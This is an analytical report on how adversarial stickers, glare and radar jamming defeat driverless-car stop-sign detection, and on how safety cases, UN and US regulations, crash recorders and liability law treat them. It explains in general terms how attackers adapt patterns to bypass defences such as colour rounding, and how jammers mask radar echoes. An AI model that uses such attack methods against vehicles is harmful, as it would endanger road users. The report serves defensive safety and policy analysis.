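| Selection: failures occur where the car is weakest or the harm is greatest | A busy road points directly at the evening sun | An attacker looks for a junction where the car misses the sign | Average error rates and average traffic become misleading |
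| Repetition: many cars meet the same cause | Shops sell T-shirts printed with road signs | An attacker leaves one object beside a busy road | Errors are no longer independent |
| Adaptation: the cause changes in response to the car | Pedestrians learn that driverless cars always give way and step out more often | An attacker redesigns a sticker after a software update | Tests made before the change lose much of their value |

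Malice can also occur without selection, repetition or adaptation. A vandal might put one downloaded sticker on a random sign and never think about it again. To an engineer estimating the risk, this is closer to litter than to a planned campaign. A developer could therefore leave motives out of the safety case but state what it assumes about selection, repetition and adaptation. Fleet data might contradict the assumption that no more than one car in a million will meet an object that defeats both sensors, whereas the assumption that nobody will want to harm the passengers is much harder to check.

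Adaptation is the hardest of the three to replace with a fixed number. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* explains why it matters whether the attacker or the developer moves first. If attackers settle on a method that does not depend on the developer's network, their inputs fall within a stable range. The developer can collect examples, train the network on them and measure how often it still fails, as with fog. If attackers instead design each input for the latest network, the developer has no stable range to sample because the inputs change with the network.

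The paper counts 18 proposed defences that proved weaker than first reported when other researchers attacked them more thoroughly. Those attacks were digital, and the specialists who ran them could try again within minutes. Someone attacking a car with stickers has to print a new one, return to the road and test it, which slows adaptation to new defences but does not prevent it.

Intent makes a practical difference after a repair. Suppose that a fleet's cars miss 100 signs a month because of low sun, and new software prevents 90 per cent of those misses. The developer can expect about 10 a month afterwards, because the sun does not adapt to the software. If one attacker's stickers had caused the 100 misses, an update that stopped 90 per cent of them might also cut the count to 10 in the first month. But the count could return to 100 when the attacker found a new pattern, so the developer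 would have to keep testing new patterns even while the count stayed low.

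## Evidence that covers both chance errors and attacks

A developer can cover low sun and hostile stickers in one assurance case and still separate them where the evidence differs. Suppose the claim is that, within its operational design domain, a car stops at the line wherever a stop sign requires it, except at a rate that the developer and the regulator have accepted. Three further claims could support this one:

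- Natural conditions: the car stops despite glare, fog, dirt, fading and anything else that nobody chose in order to mislead it.
- Chosen inputs: the car stops even if somebody has altered the sign, or has picked a junction and an hour at which the detector already fails, as long as the attack stays within a stated threat model.
- Backup: if the camera misses the sign for any reason, something else in the car makes it stop.

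If a detector misses 1 stop sign in 2,000 in natural conditions and the backup map lacks 1 in 500, the car will run a stop sign once in a million approaches, provided the two failures are independent. An attacker might put a sticker on a sign that makes the detector miss it half the time. The developer cannot predict how often this will happen, but a car approaching such a sign will run it about once in 1,000 times, because the figure for the map has not changed. Evidence about the map therefore applies to both chance errors and attacks, while the detector's ordinary miss rate applies only to chance errors. If the attacker picks a sign that is missing from the map, the car will run it half the time. The developer therefore needs to know which signs the map lacks as well as how many.

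The likelihood of an attack is hard to estimate, so the claim about inputs an attacker chooses has to be conditional. For example, the claim might be that if one sticker covers up to a tenth of a stop sign, the car runs the sign in fewer than 1 in 100 approaches. Engineers can test this without knowing how many attackers exist, although the total risk still depends on how common such stickers are.

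### What each kind of test can establish

| Evidence | Natural conditions | Chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Road mileage | Rate of misses on similar roads | How often a defence raises false alarms |
| Simulated drives | Misses in conditions that the simulator reproduces | Misses caused by known stickers |
| Common image corruptions | Sensitivity to known disturbances | A warning if mild noise already causes errors |
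| Worst-case search | Dangerous combinations that random tests overlook | Examples of inputs that fool the car |
| Attackers who know the defence | Little | How much effort it takes to defeat the defence |
| Guarantee against patches of limited size | Protection from dirt or leaves of that size | Protection from any sticker of that size |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 2,000, a fleet needs about 6,000 approaches without a miss, spread over the light and weather that the cars will face. Simulation can supply many more approaches and can put glare or a sticker at every junction, but the results depend on how accurately it models the camera. UN News reports that the United Nations rules approved in June 2026 require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria.

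Engineers choose many natural test conditions from what they know about each sensor. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) gives two typical limitations: direct sunlight blinds cameras, and radar reports "ghosts". Hoss and colleagues point out that once engineers identify such triggers, they can use them as test scenarios for the perception system. They add that the 2019 version of ISO 21448 listed aspects to check but did not specify how to test them.

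One inexpensive method is to add fog, blur, noise or contrast changes to recorded images at several levels of severity, and measure how quickly the detector's performance drops as severity increases. This shows which disturbances the detector handles badly. Estimating its failure rate on the road would also require knowing how often each disturbance occurs and how closely the artificial version resembles the real one.

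A worst-case search instead uses the result of each trial to choose the next one. Suppose that a detector fails at 1 in 10,000 combinations of sun height, sun direction and dirt on the lens. A thousand random trials would have about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure. A search that moves towards lower confidence scores may find one in far fewer trials, because scores often fall gradually near a failure. The same kind of search can design a sticker that causes a failure. In both cases, finding a failure proves that the weakness exists, but a search that finds none may have started in the wrong place or stopped too soon.

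Defences need a harder test, against attackers who know exactly how they work and design patterns to get past them. Some defences stop an ordinary search for such patterns without making the network more reliable. For example, software that rounds every colour value to a few levels hides the effect of the small changes that guide the search. An attacker who knows this can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation during the search. The search that produced the altered traffic cone used the same method for lidar cells. A useful test report would state what the attackers knew, how many attempts they made and whether they printed their patterns. The developer also has to repeat the test after each software update.

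### A guarantee against small patches

Mathematical guarantees avoid the problem of a search that ends before it finds a failure. One method protects a classifier from a patch of limited size with a set of opaque masks, placed so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it is. The software classifies the picture once with each mask and accepts the answer if all the results agree. If they disagree, it takes each masked picture that gave a minority answer and adds each of the masks in turn as a second mask. It accepts a minority answer only if that answer stays the same whichever second mask is added, and otherwise keeps the majority answer.

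Suppose the network reads the clean sign correctly under every pair of masks. No patch of the stated size can then change the final answer:

1. The mask that hides the patch always gives the right answer, so the masks can never agree on a wrong one.
2. A wrong minority answer fails as soon as the second mask hides the patch.
3. If the right answer is in the minority, the picture whose first mask hides the patch keeps giving it under every second mask.

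This proof holds regardless of what the patch contains, so it covers a lump of mud or a wet leaf as well as an attacker's computed sticker. It is one of the few kinds of evidence that apply equally to chance errors and attacks.

The guarantee is also narrow, and it applies to classifiers, not detectors. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) could certify 62.1 per cent of ImageNet test images against one square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. The stickers that hid stop signs from detectors in earlier experiments covered 20 to 25 per cent of the sign, often in more than one piece. Larger masks would hide such stickers but also more of the lettering. The method also takes a lot of computation. With 36 masks, certifying one test picture takes 666 classifications, and a car whose camera records 20 frames a second would have to run the network at least 36 times per frame,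 or 720 times a second.

Guarantees and attacks are most informative together. If the guarantee holds for 60 per cent of test signs and the system still reads 80 per cent correctly under the best attack of the same size, its true worst-case accuracy lies between those figures. An assurance case that reports only the 80 per cent figure gives the most favourable value consistent with the evidence.

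### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training improves results on the patterns used in training, but Ford and colleagues found that it can greatly reduce accuracy when the contrast changes. The improvement also may not extend to new patterns, as the 2026 experiments with road posters showed. A developer who retrains a network to resist stickers therefore has to repeat the tests in glare and fog, because the earlier results came from the network before retraining.

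Patch detection looks for a suspicious area in the image and covers it or raises an alarm. In the 2026 tests of small patches that suggested a stop sign, a defence of this kind more than halved GPT-4o's error rate.

The main drawback is likely to be false alarms. Suppose a patch detector catches 90 per cent of hostile stickers and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary signs, and one sign in a million has a hostile sticker. In a million signs, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. An alarm should therefore lead to a mild response, such as checking the map, and not to emergency braking. Automatically covering the suspicious area is risky at a junction because the software might cover a stop sign, which is also a small, strongly coloured shape.

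### Combining sensors and slowing down

How well a comparison between sensors works depends on the rule for settling disagreements. In this example, each of two sensors misses 1 real object in 100 and reports a false one in 1 of every 1,000 empty scenes, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Real objects missed | False objects accepted | What an attacker can do by fooling one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
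| Accept an object if either sensor reports it | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500 | Create a ghost |
| Accept an object only if both report it | About 1 in 50 | 1 in a million | Hide a real object |

Neither rule is best against every attack, and the same trade-off applies to chance errors. A third sensor and a majority vote would protect against both problems if only one sensor was wrong. For stop signs, a second camera of a different type would help more than lidar, which cannot read the lettering. But a sticker whose effect transfers between networks could still fool both cameras.

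A map of stop signs helps when glare, snow or stickers keep the camera from recognizing a sign, but a car that completely trusts an outdated map will stop at junctions where the sign has been removed. An intruder could also alter the map. Testing the camera in bad weather cannot show that nobody can delete a stop sign from the map, so the developer needs ordinary cybersecurity evidence.

A car's memory of earlier frames can preserve false signs as well as real ones. The developer therefore has to weigh the risk of running a stop sign against the risk of stopping for no reason. That requires figures for both risks, under chance errors and under attacks.

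Slowing down when signals conflict gives the other measures more time to work. With gentle braking, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 30 km/h, compared with 32 from 50 km/h. If the map records a stop sign that the camera does not detect, a car that slows to 30 km/h early enough can delay the decision to stop until the camera is closer to the sign, where stickers have often worked less well. Covering 45 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes about two seconds longer, which matters little if conflicts are rare. However, a car that slows unexpectedly may surprise the driver behind.

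Stopping completely has greater drawbacks than slowing, and it lets an attacker halt cars by creating a conflict on purpose. Slowing first, and stopping only if the conflict remains near the line, would reduce this problem. The car could also ask a remote assistant, but the assistant in Austin gave the wrong answer about the school bus.

### One analysis for broken and jammed sensors

*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* shows how engineers can share much of this work. The researchers, mostly from Mitsubishi Electric, applied the SOTIF improvement process to attacks on automatic emergency braking, and as part of this they built a simulator to run attack scenarios. It supports 278 variations of the car, pedestrian and cyclist tests from the Japanese and European consumer safety programmes.

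The simulator tests the car by comparing two braking decisions, one calculated from the positions that the sensors report and the other from the true positions. This test does not depend on why the sensors were wrong. Engineers could adapt it to a stop sign by checking whether the car begins to brake where a car with perfect perception would.

The researchers also tested sensor fusion in the radar-jamming scenario from their comparison of tracker settings, with the car travelling at 25 km/h and the jammer ahead of it. A radar echo travels out and back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of the distance to the pedestrian, while the jamming signal travels only one way and falls with the square of the distance to the jammer. A weak transmitter can therefore mask the echo until the car is very close to the pedestrian. With the transmitter 30 metres away and as strong as the car's radar,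 the radar detected the pedestrian only when the distance was nearly zero, and the car hit him. When the car also used its camera, it stopped safely.

The result is relevant to both chance errors and attacks, because a camera that compensates for a jammed radar should also compensate for a broken one. Nothing interfered with the camera in that run, so the result does not show that the pair resists an attacker who jams the radar and fools the camera at once. The evidence also comes only from simulation. Crashes became more likely when the jammer was stronger or closer. The researchers take this as proof that the simulation is valid, but a simulator could reproduce that trend and still give the wrong distances.

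The method shows the scenarios in which the car fails, but not how often they will occur, so the developer still has to deal with likelihood separately in each branch.

### UN Regulation 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets cybersecurity conditions for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, and the certificate lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must do an "exhaustive" risk assessment, put proportionate protections in place and test them before approval. It must also be able to detect attacks and report on them at least once a year.

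An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider, but altered road signs are not among them. One entry, "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", clearly covers radar jamming. Another covers manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet to deceive a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a sign deceives a camera in a similar way, from outside and without changing any software. But the annex lists the magnet example under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, and a road sign is not one of those systems.

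Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so the missing entry is not an exemption. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, so whether it covers roadside objects is as open to argument as it is under ISO/SAE 21434. The requirements of the two documents match closely, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority.

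The protections listed in the annex are of limited use against a sticker on a road sign. For interference with sensors, the annex calls for security controls on systems with remote access, which would not help a camera read the sign. If a listed protection does not suit the risk, the manufacturer must find another. Elsewhere, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data, which would also help against glare.

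Regulation 155 requires a separate cybersecurity assessment and approval but does not prevent a manufacturer from using the same tests in its safety work. Under the regulation, the approval authority's staff should understand both safety and cybersecurity. UNECE names ISO 26262, the 2019 version of ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples of the risk assessment knowledge they need.

### The UN rules on automated driving

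The UN vehicle forum voted for two parallel sets of rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. NHTSA, the US regulator, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country in that group is expected to start incorporating all or part of the template into its own rules, or explain in writing why it cannot.

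The binding regulation, provisionally numbered 185, was not yet law after the vote. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do so by the end of January 2027, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at once. UN News had expected it to take effect sooner, within about a month.

Both texts require one safety case for the driving system, made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected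 Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A careful driver would stop at a stop sign with a small sticker on it, so this benchmark, read literally, covers the sticker whether or not it was meant as an attack.

The rules are less specific about attacks. Based on the drafts, Inside Global Tech reports that systems must incorporate cybersecurity and that regulators will check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After almost ten years of published experiments, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that an altered stop sign is unforeseeable. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), published by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle-security company with an interest in the subject, describes the cybersecurity provisions as consistent with Regulation 155. A manufacturer selling where both regulations apply would prepare a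 safety case for one and a cybersecurity assessment for the other, and could include the sticker attack in both.

The sticker could still be left out of reports under a proposal for the accompanying guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the proposed change to the list of reportable cybersecurity incidents. The earlier wording referred to a compromised electronic control unit, one of the car's computers, and a sticker does not compromise any computer. The new wording is broader and covers any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant unit, but whether it covers the sticker depends on whether a misleading sign counts as such a threat. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for the UN working group's next meeting, planned for 7 to 11 December 2026, includes the safety case, SOTIF assessments and end-to-end systems.

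### UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and the US guidance

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American safety organisation UL, is built around a single safety case. Developers must have a security plan and account for it in the safety case, but other documents cover the details of security engineering. The stop-sign argument fits this structure well, since its branch for inputs chosen by an attacker refers to the security work for evidence.

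ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing and validating Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. It also covers cybersecurity where it overlaps with safety. This is a reason to consider safety and security together in the sticker case, although a company following the guidance would still do most of its security work under ISO/SAE 21434.

NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) has the most explicit text on altered signs but is among the least binding documents. It advises manufacturers to consider the manipulation of sensor signals, including road sign modification, camera blinding, and the jamming of lidar and radar. The guidance is voluntary and does not call for an assurance case, either joint or separate. A manufacturer that follows it would at least have to decide which team tests the detector on altered signs.

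## Investigation, liability and the law when intent is unknown or proven

A driverless taxi fails to stop at a stop sign with a sticker on it and hits a cyclist. The police want to know whether somebody committed a crime, the vehicle regulator wants to know whether the taxi has a safety defect, and the cyclist wants to know who will pay. Whoever put up the sticker may have meant to cause a crash, or may never have thought about cars. That person's intent matters a great deal to the police but much less to the regulator and the cyclist.

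### What investigators can recover

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | The car's speed and braking before the crash | What the cameras saw |
| Stored camera images | How the sign looked during the approach | Who changed it |
| Software logs | What the detector reported and how the planner responded | Why the detector missed the sign |
| The sign and sticker | Fingerprints, glue, the printing method, a match with a published pattern | Whether the person wanted to cause a crash |
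| Records from other vehicles | When the sticker appeared and which other cars missed the sign | Who was there, unless a camera recorded them |

Investigators cannot tell from the log alone whether glare or a sticker caused the detector to miss the sign, but the stored images may help. If the sign looks clean and well lit except for the sticker, engineers can remove the sticker digitally and run the detector again. If the sign's score rose from 0.31 to 0.95, that would be strong evidence that the sticker caused the miss. It would not show who put the sticker there or whether they knew what it would do.

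Other cars can help establish when the sign was altered. If 1,000 cars from one fleet pass the junction each day at even intervals, one passes about every 86 seconds. Investigators could find the last image of the clean sign and the first image of the altered one, then look for nearby camera footage from the minute and a half between them. This works only if the cars keep images of signs they read correctly.

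### What vehicles must record

Most new cars in the United States have an event data recorder, which saves a short record of the car's movement when it crashes. US rules do not require the recorder to store camera images or the detector's output. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the original rule requires five seconds of data from before the crash, with two readings a second. At 50 km/h, that gives about ten readings over the last 69 metres.

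NHTSA found that five seconds of data was often too short to capture critical manoeuvres in crashes at junctions. A newer rule requires 20 seconds of data with ten readings a second. It will apply to a quarter of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers.

The recorder may save nothing when a car hits a cyclist. Under the US rule, it must save data if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or if the crash sets off an airbag or a similar device. Suppose a 1,800-kilogram taxi travelling at 50 km/h hits a crossing cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. If the taxi carries both along, it slows by 50 × 90/1,890, or about 2.4 km/h, by conservation of momentum. This change is well below the threshold, although the cyclist could be badly injured.

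The UN rules approved in June 2026 go further for automated vehicles by requiring a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposed change to the draft that would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. At 50 km/h, a car covers 97 metres in seven seconds, so the images would probably show the sign if the crash happened at the junction. If the taxi ran the sign and hit nobody, there might be no triggering event and therefore no images.

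Even the binding version of these rules will not bind countries that object or decline to apply it, according to the United Nations notice.

Even a complete crash recording is useless if someone deletes it. In its comments on the US rule, a vehicle technology group at the engineering organisation IEEE warned that outsiders could obtain or delete crash data through a car's diagnostic port, and proposed encrypted digital keys to prevent this. The group also wanted recorders to distinguish human driving from machine driving. That would show who was in control of the car, but it would not identify a person who had altered a road sign.

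### What manufacturers must report

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, named manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or Level 2 feature was in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Companies report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit something.

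The taxi company would therefore have to report the cyclist's injury within five days, whether sunlight or a sticker had hidden the sign. The five days would start as soon as the company learned of the crash, even from an unverified news report or customer complaint. If the taxi ran the sign and another driver swerved to avoid the taxi and hit a lamp post, that would also count as a crash involving the taxi.

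NHTSA's order does not require a report if there was no collision, and in 2026 the agency declined to add near misses because this would increase the burden on companies. A sticker on a stop sign could therefore make dozens of cars run it before one of them had a reportable crash. When a company learns new information about a serious crash, it must update certain entries in its report, including the severity, the damage, the availability of data and a written narrative. The company could mention a sticker in the narrative, but tampering with a road sign is not one of the listed entries.

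The draft UN rules require manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving. This could include cases where a vehicle misses a stop sign but doesn't crash, depending on how the final text defines those occurrences.

### Whether altering the sign is a crime

The main federal law against hacking in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It applies to people who access a computer without authorisation, and to people who knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation.

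Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), three of whom had worked on the stop-sign experiments, apply the act to an invented case in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* An engineer at a driverless car company finds a way to deface a stop sign so that the company's cars accelerate instead of stopping. The company's founder takes his own fleet off the road and defaces signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle, injuring somebody.

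A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted information to the car through the sign and endangered the public. US courts have interpreted the act broadly when public safety was at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court applied it to a man who jammed a police and emergency dispatch system with a radio signal.

The founder's lawyer could reply that his client bypassed no security measure and broke no terms of service. A small change to the visible world is also hard to call a transmission, and the car's detector arguably suffered no damage "without authorisation". In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler had found a sequence of buttons that made an electronic poker machine declare him the winner. The court declined to apply the act because he had not circumvented anything.

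Calo and colleagues conclude that the two sides have about equally strong cases. The founder's malice doesn't settle the matter, because it is unclear whether his act counts as hacking. They also worry that if it did, someone who wears make-up to confuse a facial recognition camera at an airport could be guilty too, and a person who defaces a sign might be attempting to attack every car that passes, even those with human drivers.

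The act does not exempt research, so the same uncertainty affects engineers who test cars with altered signs. Calo and colleagues recommend adding a research exemption. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue under the act. The Supreme Court narrowed another part of the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search. The ruling did not address transmissions that cause damage, so the founder's case remains unsettled.

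Prosecutors can avoid the problem by using ordinary criminal law, since the founder had no right to alter a stop sign. In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere intentionally with traffic equipment, including road signs, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. The section also covers interference with vehicles, so it could apply to somebody who sticks film over a taxi's lidar.

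Prosecutors using section 22A have to prove that the accused meant to interfere with the sign, but not that they meant to hurt anybody. A shopkeeper who covers a stop sign with an advertisement could be guilty without malice. A small sticker is a harder case, because a reasonable person might see no danger in a sign that is still easy to read. But the section also takes into account what the accused knew, and somebody who had downloaded a pattern designed to fool cars would know of a danger that a person decorating the sign would not.

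### Whether the vehicle has a defect

Under US vehicle safety law, whether a vehicle has a defect does not depend on an attacker's motives. NHTSA describes its task as protecting the public against unreasonable risk of accidents "because of the design, construction, or performance of a motor vehicle".

The best-known safety recall prompted by a security weakness involved the Jeep Cherokee. In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of one through its internet-connected entertainment system and cut its power on a highway while a *Wired* journalist was driving. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to update their software. The company said it had found no defect and knew of no injuries from such an attack, and added that unauthorised remote manipulation was a crime.

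The recall therefore went ahead without a malicious attack or a culprit. Fiat Chrysler acted voluntarily, so no court had to decide whether a car that criminals can take over is defective. In one respect, the Jeep's weakness was more serious than a vulnerability to stickers, because an attacker could reach many cars from far away. By contrast, McAfee's tape test led to no planned fix for the older Mobileye cameras.

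If NHTSA investigated the taxi, it could look for a defect without finding out who put up the sticker. The likelihood of further attacks would still matter, because it affects whether the risk is unreasonable. A sticker design published online that works on every taxi of one model would be a stronger reason for a recall than a pattern that worked once in unusual light.

The hacking law does not make companies liable for designing vulnerable products. Calo and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which already acts against companies with poor data security, could also act against those whose products are too easy to trick.

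### Who compensates the victim

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on defective products. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The directive treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for not supplying an update needed to keep the product safe. The victim does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

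Under Article 13, when a defect and a third party's act together cause harm, the third party's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The directive's preamble gives the example of somebody exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, but the article covers any act or omission by a third party. A court could therefore apply it to a sticker without deciding whether the sticker counts as a cybersecurity attack. The 1985 rules already contained a similar provision. American product liability is mostly state law, and some states reduce a manufacturer's share when somebody else was also at fault.

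The directive also helps victims who cannot examine the car's software. The cyclist must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer fails to produce the taxi's logs, the court must presume that the taxi was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence would be difficult to use for brittleness in general, because the stop-sign experiments have been published.

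EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover products that go on the market or into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A taxi sold and put into service in November 2026 will stay under the old rules even if it crashes in 2030.

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victim if a vehicle that the government has classed as automated causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. If a deliberate attack caused the accident, the victim can therefore be compensated before anyone identifies the attacker.

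### The same crash with and without a culprit

Suppose that the taxi hits the cyclist in an EU country, and that the new directive applies.

| | Culprit known | Culprit unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | Possible; the person's knowledge and intent affect which one | None until somebody identifies a suspect |
| Safety recall | Possible | Possible |
| Compensation if the taxi was defective | The manufacturer owes the full amount and may recover part of it from the culprit | The manufacturer owes the full amount |
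| Compensation if the taxi was not defective | The culprit is liable; motor insurance may also pay | Motor insurance or a national compensation scheme may pay |

If the sticker was small and any careful driver would have read the sign, the cyclist has a good argument that the taxi was defective. If the injury is worth €200,000, the manufacturer owes all of it, whether or not the police find a culprit. If they find one, national law may let the manufacturer claim a contribution. A court might put the culprit's share at 80 per cent, or €160,000, but if the culprit can pay only €10,000, the manufacturer would still bear €190,000. Proof of malice could make the contribution harder to collect, because liability insurance usually excludes harm that the insured person caused on purpose.

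Finding the culprit matters more to the cyclist if the taxi was not defective. For example, somebody might have put a bag over a new sign that was not yet on any map, at a junction where a careful human driver would also have driven on. The cyclist's claim against the manufacturer would then probably fail. The cyclist could sue whoever covered the sign, but if that person was not identified, any compensation would depend on the country's traffic liability and insurance rules.
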